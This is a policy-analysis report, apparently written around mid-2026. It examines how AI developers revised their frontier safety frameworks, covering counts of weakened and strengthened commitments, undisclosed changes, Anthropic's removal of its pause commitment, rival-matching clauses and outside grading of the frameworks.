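Zhu counted 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The table combines xAI's four revisions, one of which changed a single commitment.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 |
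| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI trial version to 2 (April 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, four revisions (February 2025 to June 2026) | 43 | 23 | 22 |
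| Total | 230 | 77 | 173 |

(The first two columns add up to 307 rather than 306, because the study counts 24 changes to existing commitments in Google DeepMind's 3.0 revision in one place and 23 in another.)

In nine of the twelve revisions, most changes weakened commitments. The exceptions were Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's version 2 and an xAI revision in December 2025 that changed only four existing commitments.

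Weakenings remain the majority under other ways of counting. Their share falls from 75% to 70% without the 54 changes that went in both directions, and to about 58% if all of those count as strengthenings. Anthropic made 103 of the 230 weakenings, but the share among the other companies is still 67%. The share shows little sign of a trend, at 78% for revisions before 2026 and 72% for those since.

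However, the 75% excludes the 173 new commitments companies added, which have no earlier version to compare with. Together with the 77 strengthenings, they bring the number of changes that require more of a company to 250, against 230 that require less or move a duty elsewhere. By this count, the frameworks became slightly more demanding.

That result depends on Meta. Without its revision, weakenings outnumber strengthenings and additions by 219 to 180.

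The overall result also depends on whether new commitments make up for weakened ones. Suppose a company drops a promise to stop training dangerous models, then promises to publish a report and appoint a safety officer. Its framework has gained two commitments and lost one, but most people worried about catastrophic risk would prefer the old version. A count treats all commitments as equal, so it can't show whether the framework as a whole became stronger or weaker.

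The count does show that the frameworks have not worked as a ratchet, at least in their wording. The earlier versions contained 536 commitments, counting each one once for every revision it went through. Companies weakened, removed or relocated 43% of them, strengthened 14%, and left the remaining 43% much as they were. The overall standard could still have risen despite the commitments that were weakened or removed.

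### Thresholds that lost their numbers

Some revisions weakened a commitment by removing a figure that outsiders could have checked. Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) set a capability threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model met the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, seven months later, Google wrote only "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

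Google also deleted the word "can". The old threshold covered any model able to double the pace of research, even if nobody had used it that way, while the new one requires the acceleration to have already happened. Losing "can" arguably matters more than losing the number, because the threshold is meant to warn of a danger.

The same revision shows why such changes can be hard to classify. In version 2.0, a model reached one of the thresholds for cyberattacks if it cut an attacker's costs by "an order of magnitude or more", compared with the AI tools of 2024. In version 3.0, it has to provide enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The new wording has no number, which makes it harder to check. But the new baseline should make the threshold easier to reach, because it counts all the help a model provides, including help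 that the 2024 tools could already give.

xAI had a numerical condition for releasing a model, which was a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie. In June 2026 the company replaced it with unspecified acceptance criteria for each risk, "incorporating a margin of security". The old limit was extremely lax, since a model could be dishonest almost half the time and still pass. But anyone who ran the test could have checked whether xAI was keeping to it.

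Naver had aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. Its new framework includes an assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards, but gives no numerical interval or performance threshold for them.

### Less certain access for outsiders

In its 2023 trial framework, OpenAI said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. This was meant to deepen red-teaming and other tests of what the models could do. Zhu found that version 2 has only a clause on outside evaluation that leaves the decision to OpenAI. This change is not among the twelve that OpenAI listed at the end of the new framework.

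xAI's draft of February 2025 contained a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards by red-teaming. By August the company had replaced the sentence with one that Zhu judged weaker because of who would do the testing. xAI published no explanation of this or any of its other revisions.

OpenAI narrowed its framework in other ways too. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI also added a footnote under which a model it makes by compressing or fine-tuning another model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the original was below the High threshold.

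Zhu counts 30 weakenings and 2 strengthenings in this revision. OpenAI described the same revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as bringing "a sharper focus" and "stronger requirements" for reducing risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by the outside critic AI Lab Watch, called the new version "clearly better" than the old one, citing its more sensible structure and much fuller treatment of the danger that a model inside the company might act against its developers' wishes. The post also called the framework "underspecified and totally inadequate".

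These judgements can both be true, because a framework can become clearer and cover a neglected danger while most of the promises carried over from the old version become weaker.

### Meta's revision

Meta's revision added the most new commitments and is one of the hardest to judge. In its 2025 framework, Meta wrote that "we will stop development" of a model that reached the critical threshold if the company could not mitigate the risk. According to the change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in 2026 Meta changed the measure for that threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the measure for the high threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

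The difference is probably smaller than these labels suggest. The old promise to stop applied only when Meta could not reduce the danger. The new framework allows further development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and release only after Meta has implemented and validated safeguards. Under either version, Meta decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The main change is in the default, which has moved from withholding such a model to releasing it once the safeguards are ready.

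Meta also made its thresholds cover more models. Previously, a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack to be covered. The Center for AI Policy had pointed out that this test might exempt a model if another model, or a small group of experts, could give the same help. A model now meets the high threshold if it could "substantially contribute" to an attack.

The additions are substantial. Meta now promises to:

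- publish a report on risks and safeguards when it releases a new frontier model, and update it after a major incident;
- publish a description of how each frontier model should behave, then test whether the model follows it;
- regularly assess the risk of a catastrophe from models that it uses only internally;
- assess whether people could lose control of a model, a danger that its earlier thresholds did not cover.

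Meta is also developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework. Several of the 57 additions probably come from the single duty to publish risk reports, because Meta details what the reports will include. A company that had written the same duty in one sentence would have scored one addition.

On balance, Meta's new framework seems more demanding than its old one, chiefly because it covers more models and requires much more disclosure. Meta started late and from a fairly low base, so a race to the top would produce this kind of catching up. The change is weaker evidence about whether the leading companies keep strengthening their own commitments.

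### Google's change of direction

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google said that if its safeguards were insufficient, its response might involve putting release or further development "on hold". Version 3.0 omits this, although it still lists conditions for going ahead. Google also said in version 2.0 that a safety case, the written argument that a model's risks are low enough, "will be updated through red-teaming" after release. In version 3.0, Google said only that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

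But in version 3.0, Google also extended its checks on models that could speed up AI research. It now had to approve a safety case before using these models internally on a large scale, as well as before releasing them.

Google strengthened more commitments than it weakened in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. It added a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. It also raised the recommended security for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The new security level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, through measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the revision an improvement overall but found the new governance section thin and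 noted that Google still relied mostly on its own judgement.

This is the study's best example of a company raising its own minimum after lowering parts of it. However, Google did not restore the "2x", and one revision is not enough to tell whether the change will last.

### A commitment that fell to the legal minimum

Microsoft used to promise an explicit discussion every six months about how to improve its framework. In February 2026 it changed the interval to at least every twelve months "to align with regulatory obligations", as it put it. The EU code of practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least once every twelve months.

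Google had moved towards the same interval by tightening a looser commitment. In version 2.0 it promised only to review its framework "periodically", while in version 3.0 it promised to update it at least once a year. In version 3.1 it reduced this to a review at least once a year. Meta's new framework also has a twelve-month limit.

This is a small example of what the ceiling hypothesis predicts. A common minimum seems to have given a vague commitment a deadline, but Microsoft, which had promised more, reduced its commitment to that minimum. The commitment is administrative, and Microsoft can still hold the discussions more often. However, Microsoft's own explanation links the reduction to regulation, which is more direct evidence of a minimum lowering effort than the rest of the study provides.

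### How much the companies disclosed

Zhu also compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a change log or an announcement. Zhu classed a change as announced if someone reading only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partially announced if the company named the commitment or its general subject but did not say how it had changed, and silent otherwise.

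From these codes Zhu calculates a *silent revision rate*, which covers additions too, in two ways:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to 3.0 contained 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and made 27 silently. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 27 / 86 = 0.31. The strict rate also counts the partially announced changes and is (27 + 31) / 86 = 0.67.

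Anthropic openly announced that it had removed its pause commitment, for example. It also announced a new schedule for its risk reports, but did not say that this replaced an old rule. That rule required a full assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind its training. Zhu coded this change as partially announced. Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

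Across the eight revisions for which companies published an account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google's version 3.1 to 86% for Microsoft. A long account was not necessarily complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words, and Google's account of version 3.1 ran to 358.

The lenient rate is much less certain than the strict one. It was 53% before Zhu re-examined the rows on which the models disagreed and reclassified many changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting all the changes in one section of a framework as a single change lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

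Companies were less open about weakenings than strengthenings. Under the strict definition, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google fully announced none of the 23 weakenings in its two revisions, but announced eight of the ten strengthenings in version 3.1. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented version 3.0 as covering more risks and refining how Google assessed them. According to Zhu, Google also said in the announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability thresholds, which include the one that lost its "2x".

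Under the lenient definition, the difference almost disappears: 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Companies mentioned the general subject about as often in both cases, but they were less likely to make the change clear when a commitment had become weaker than when one had become stronger.

The evidence for this difference is moderate. The difference appears in seven of the eight revisions, but some of those had only two or four strengthenings, and in one the gap was two percentage points. Zhu's significance test treats every change as independent, although one team probably wrote all the changes in a revision and the account of them. The result also depends on the line between announced and partially announced, where the coders disagreed most.

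The blogger thezvi had earlier told readers, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, not to rely on OpenAI's list of changes because it "is incomplete." Meta made two material changes to its 2025 framework without issuing a new version number. One narrowed the framework's scope to exclude models that only matched the most capable existing ones.

A redline can show changes that a written summary hides. Zhu examined Anthropic's redline of the revision from 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes, four of which weakened the framework. Anthropic's written summaries alone would have left two of the five at least partly hidden. But a redline also marks every trivial edit, so readers have to work out which changes matter.

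### Innocent explanations

Companies may have promised too much in their first frameworks, which they wrote before they had much experience testing models for severe risks. Some promises probably turned out to be useless or impossible to keep. Replacing one of these with a weaker promise that the company will keep may not make its models less safe. Google warned in version 2.0 of its framework that it expected the framework "to evolve substantially".

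Evaluators have also learned more about what to test. Fixed tests become less useful as models improve, so a company might reasonably prefer expert judgement that draws on many kinds of evidence. This could explain why some of the numbers were removed. The explanation is less convincing when a company replaces them with nothing that can be checked. If companies had learned to measure these risks better, they would probably have replaced at least some of the old figures with better ones.

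Zhu checked for duties that had moved to other documents and found eight cases, six of them silent under the strict definition. Leaving them out does not change the 75%. For example, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance framework without telling readers of the new policy where they had gone. Anthropic has since removed the first three versions of that framework from its website, so outsiders can read the framework's list of changes but can't check it. Zhu did not use OpenAI's separate governance framework because it was published in May 2026, thirteen months after the revision in question.

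The method may also exaggerate the decline. On Zhu's scale of obligation, a promise already worded as "we will" can't become firmer, but it can weaken to "we intend to" or "we may". Its scope and thresholds can still become stricter or looser. Companies often become more ambitious by taking on new duties, which Zhu counts as additions and therefore leaves out of the 75%.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes the same difficulty. It found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat unless companies list and explain their changes. Zhu's data supply much of that list but not the companies' reasons, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. The people who write a change log may simply be most interested in what they have added.

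This comparison covers only the frameworks' wording, and the companies' practice may have changed differently. OpenAI could still give governments access to its models without promising to, and Google could treat a doubling in the pace of research as crossing its threshold. Conversely, Meta could publish reports with little detail and still meet most of its 57 new commitments.

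## Why Anthropic removed its pause commitment

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. The first three revisions kept the commitment to pause, and the fourth, version 3.0, removed it in February 2026. In 2023 the company wrote that rivals' behaviour could not excuse its own, but by 2026 its only remaining promises to delay a model depended on what rivals did.

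### The original promise

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic's models were then at level 2. Before training a level 3 model, the company had to make its security strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights. It could release the model only if expert testers had tried and failed to get help from it in causing a catastrophe. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

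A model can become dangerous between two tests, so the policy included a safety margin. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and it aimed to trigger the warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that level were 600 units, the warning should come at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger the warning, but its next test would come at 396, well short of 600.

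Two passages dealt with other developers. In the first, Anthropic measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable from its own. In the second, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards is very unlikely to have counted as such an emergency.

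### Looser rules in 2024 and 2025

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and reported a few lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area lacked the required sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin.

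Anthropic had therefore relaxed two rules it had just failed to keep, as a critic of voluntary standards would predict. Its explanation is also plausible. The three-month schedule had led to rushed testing, and nobody could calculate the margin with confidence.

Version 2.0 was stricter in other ways. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well short of it. That is why Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for a model in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic also promised to hire an outsider about once a year to check whether it was following its own procedures.

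The same version widened the exception for rivals to cover careless competitors as well as rogue states. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent measures, posing a serious risk to the world. Its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

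Anthropic made two shorter revisions in 2025. In March, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and split the threshold for AI research in two. It also dropped a 2023 promise to define the tests for level 4 before training any level 3 model. The company said that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in distinct levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

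In May, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that large-scale misuse was more likely to come from tricking the model than from stealing it, and that few employees could carry out such a theft.

These arguments may be right, but Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time that same month, so each revision removed an obligation just before it would have applied.

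Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the pause rule. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company would first look for temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the weakness was in security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

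### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for every frontier developer. Some of these recommendations were Anthropic's own commitments in earlier versions.

| A model that could | What Anthropic will do in any case | What it recommends for the industry |
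|---|---|---|
| help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| help expert teams make new weapons of these kinds | extend ASL-3 safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
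| sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | report on the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring | make a strong argument that it will not do so |
| automate the work of large research teams | carry out security research, log critical development work, test the model's alignment and publish the findings | make a strong argument that covers state attackers, the company's own staff and the model's goals |

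The last row has the widest gap. In version 2.2, Anthropic required security against theft by states once a model could dramatically speed up AI research. In version 3.0, it only recommends that level of security and does not promise to wait until it can make the strong argument in the right-hand column.

Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for this. The first is the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own models that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. The goals are not binding, but the company grades itself on them in public and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. By April 2026 it had met two easy goals, which were to launch some ambitious security research projects and to finish an internal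 report on data retention. Anthropic replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

The second is the *Risk Report*, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers released models and any internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks, and it explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the dangers. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because other companies' models already make the overall risk high, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, must then approve the report. These requirements are more demanding than those in the 2024 footnote.

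Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that can automate research, as in the last row of the table, and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and are free to publish criticism. However, Anthropic and its trust decide whether the conditions are met, and Anthropic chooses the reviewers. Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0, defended these strict conditions. He argued that Anthropic had almost no experience with such reviews and would find it hard to answer an unfair one without revealing confidential details. The company was already running trial reviews.

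Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were close to reaching. Under version 2.2, once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write a case showing that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 came two weeks later and kept only one threshold for AI research, roughly the higher of the earlier two. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, so the public lost less information than the change in wording suggests.

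### Revisions after February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026:

- Version 3.1 (2 April) made it explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) gave the trust power to demand an outside review and to veto the choice of reviewers.
- Version 3.3 (26 May) rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.
- Version 3.4 (8 July) changed the threshold for automated research and the rules on who sees the full Risk Reports.

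Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not restore the pause commitment. There, the company writes that in cases the policy does not cover, it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent, and nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

The trust's new powers strengthen the policy, because someone other than management can now start a review. The change to the weapons threshold is harder to classify, because it counts smaller disasters but requires a more capable model. The old wording covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording covers damage comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

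Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold for automated research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic specified that the second test measures the overall rate of progress, so it would not be met if AI tools doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement, which would not yet be happening in that case. But the same threshold determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when Anthropic's promises to delay a model can apply, so a narrower definition postpones both.

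Anthropic also restricted who sees the complete Risk Reports. Under version 3.0 it shared them with all staff who had regular clearance, but under version 3.4 it need only share them with 200 employees, while the rest get a copy with minimal redactions. At the same time, it committed to disclosing each redaction in the public version.

### The reasons for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main argument, quoted by PC Gamer, was that a company that paused alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

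The second argument was that no company could meet the higher requirements without help from a government. Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it wrote that this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers in that time except pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

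When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it hoped that test results showing danger would persuade governments to act. The results turned out to be ambiguous, and the US government became less interested in regulation. Lyon and Maxwell's model also predicts weaker voluntary commitments when a law becomes less likely, but because companies no longer need to head off the law. Anthropic instead says that it needed the government's help and did not get it.

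Karnofsky put most weight on a third argument, that the old rules distorted safety work. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, so staff were under enormous pressure to find that it had not. He had felt this pressure himself, though he did not think staff had made unreasonable decisions. The rules also drew effort towards a few prominent measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, and perhaps away from many small improvements in ordinary security.

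In his view, a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The requirement to make models resist misuse for biological weapons was such a goal, and it got busy teams across the company to cooperate on something they might otherwise have neglected. The level 4 goals were so far out of reach that they gave nobody a reason to hurry. He compared them to trying to set a world record over five kilometres, when most people run faster if they try to beat their own best time.

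Every company that judges its own models faces this pressure. The more a threshold restricts the company, the more reason the company has to find that its models haven't crossed it. Anthropic responded by removing the pause commitment. It could instead have kept the commitment and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, which would have reduced the conflict of interest. Karnofsky doubted whether suitable reviewers existed, which is a partial answer to this suggestion.

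### Whether the promise was ever unconditional

Many readers felt that Anthropic had broken its word. The company had opened version 2.2 of the policy by calling it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's submission to the British government, described a requirement to pause training in the same terms as the company's 2023 announcement. One critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Others said that people had made career decisions because of the policy.

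Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the text had always allowed for rivals that did not follow similar rules. He had expected large changes to a first attempt at a new kind of policy, and had never seen a voluntary pause by one company as a main goal. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding promise. He also denied that the policy was easy to revise, saying that he began pushing for this revision in February 2025 and that it took a year.

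The texts support him only in part. Every version allowed for revision, and from October 2024 the footnote on rivals was broad enough to cover a careless competitor. But the 2023 version had no such exception, and its rule against counting rivals' models weakens his case. By Anthropic's own account, the situation described in the broader footnote had not arisen by February 2026, so the exception did not apply. Anthropic instead rewrote the rule in advance, partly because Karnofsky expected that invoking the exception later would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could scrap such commitments when inconvenient.

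A harsher objection is that the pause commitment never set a minimum standard, because Anthropic dropped it before it required any sacrifice. thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people now expected some effort from the company, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Karnofsky conceded much of this when he wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy.

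The objection does not apply to the whole policy. The ASL-3 requirements took money and staff time, and Anthropic met them and has kept them. They worked as a minimum standard in practice, although the company narrowed the security requirement shortly before meeting it. Anthropic never had to act on the pause commitment, so its record can't show whether it would have paused.

Researchers at GovAI reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but later became more positive. They saw three options for a company that could not meet its own requirements: it could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or openly drop the promise and offer something else. The second option would tempt the company to understate how much risk it was adding. The researchers preferred the third, and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

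They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have publicly signalled danger, while a report in which the company admits to high risk but defends a release would attract much less attention. They suggested commitments that Anthropic could easily have made alone, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before the release of any model above a certain level. They added that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should be campaigning harder for it.

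One critic argued that developers are partly responsible for political will, and that Anthropic should tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. A defender replied that the company was already promoting outside audits and new laws by publishing its risks and saying what the whole industry would need to do. Another critic complained that few people had mentioned how much money the company's leaders stood to make if it succeeded.

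In the July policy, Anthropic says it expects "to lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks from AI". It adds that it can't guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

### How rival clauses work

Anthropic now sets out its position on competitors in an appendix, which describes three situations:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate research, it will delay the model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
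- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match their safeguards and delay its own model until it does.
- If a competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay if the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. This is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for, and it is probably the most likely one. GovAI pointed out that the old policy started with strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to weaken them if rivals did not match them, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind. GovAI welcomed the third promise as support for a race to the top.

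Section 4.3 of OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google was vaguer, writing in version 2.0 of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

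The "uniquely enable" test in Meta's 2025 framework, which Meta has since dropped, could have had much the same effect without a separate clause.

Such clauses can lower the minimum standard even if no company wants to be careless. Suppose companies A and B both run their safeguards at level 8 on a common scale, and each may drop to the level it believes the other is at. Neither can see the other's safeguards directly, so each underestimates the other's level by 1. A thinks B is at 7 and drops to 7. B then thinks A is at 6 and drops to 6. The table shows their levels after each has moved twice.

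| What the clause allows | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Match the rival's estimated level | 5 | 4 |
| Stay at least half a point above the estimate | 6.5 | 6 |
| Stay at least one point above the estimate | 8 | 8 |
| Match the rival, but only on confirmed evidence | 8 | 8 |

OpenAI's clause has both protections, a margin above the rival and a confirmation requirement. Anthropic's 2024 footnote had neither, and a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold could alone have triggered it. Confirmation prevents a decline that starts from a mistake, but not one that starts from a real cut. If B lowers its standard to 5 to release a product and A can confirm it, A may drop to just above 5.

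The same clause can keep a minimum standard in place if it works as a threat. If B knows that A will notice a cut and respond at once, B gains little by cutting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep each other to a safe pace in this way, although the threat weakens when each firm learns of the other's progress only after a delay.

Promises to match a careful rival can also raise a floor. Suppose companies A and B would each choose a safety level of 5 alone, and each promises to go to 8 if the other does. Both could stay at 5, because neither has a reason to move first, but 8 is also stable once both are there. A law, a joint agreement or one company willing to go first could move them from 5 to 8. But suppose a third company, C, stays at 3. Anthropic's second promise applies only if every relevant competitor is careful, so if A and B had made the same promise, C's lower level would release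 them both.

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its three situations applies. For this reason, Karnofsky expected the appendix to do little good or harm. He thought it could help prevent a race to the bottom if all the leading companies showed each other evidence of their safeguards, but at present they mostly see what their rivals choose to publish.

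## Whether outside graders see improvement

Several organisations grade AI companies on safety, and repeated grades can help distinguish the three hypotheses. Under a ratchet, the leading company's score holds steady or rises while the weaker companies catch up. Under a ceiling, the weaker companies' scores also rise, but the leader's falls towards them. Under erosion, most scores fall. The comparison works only if graders measure the same things in the same way each time, which they have rarely done.

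### Twelve frameworks on one scale

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has graded the text of the frameworks in the most detail. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100% for a full and detailed commitment. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may" do something.

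Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (both 18%), xAI and Nvidia (both 16%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%. SaferAI set an aspirational standard, so the low scores are less informative than the differences between companies.

SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the strongest practice found at any of the twelve in each area. SaferAI calls this the "peer ceiling", but this report calls it the *best-of-peers score* to avoid confusion with a minimum standard that becomes a limit. Suppose one company scores 90% on outside audits and 10% on emergency drills, and another scores the reverse. Each averages 50%, but their best-of-peers score is 90%.

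| Area | Median | Best single company | Best-of-peers score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Setting thresholds and acceptable levels of risk | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The overall best-of-peers score is three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's. Most companies' frameworks therefore lack stronger practices that already exist in the industry.

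The gap is widest in governance, where copying should be easiest. G42 promises yearly outside audits, Nvidia promises regular safety drills, Microsoft puts named senior executives in charge of risk decisions, and Naver gives its board or a risk committee the final say. None of these practices needs new research, and banks and nuclear operators have done similar things for decades. If reputation and recruiting spread good practices between AI companies, visible ones that are easy to adopt should have spread early. Companies have less to copy on thresholds, where even the best practices together reach only 39%.

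The 54% is probably somewhat too high. If all twelve companies deserve 25% on a criterion and a grader generously gives one of them 50%, the best-of-peers score is 50%. Companies outside the leading five developers hold 16 of the 65 top scores, and Stelling and colleagues note that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI helped write G42's framework. A company may have an internal audit team that its framework doesn't mention.

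### Revisions that lowered scores

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was grading them. xAI lost marks on outside checks of its safeguards, replication of its tests, outside audit, emergency procedures and sharing information with authorities, largely because it had changed "would" to "may". Google DeepMind lost marks on the precision of its thresholds, on monitoring whether its safeguards still work, on defining how much risk it will accept, and on who can challenge a decision. Its new framework no longer named the three internal councils that reviewed such decisions. It also let the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models.

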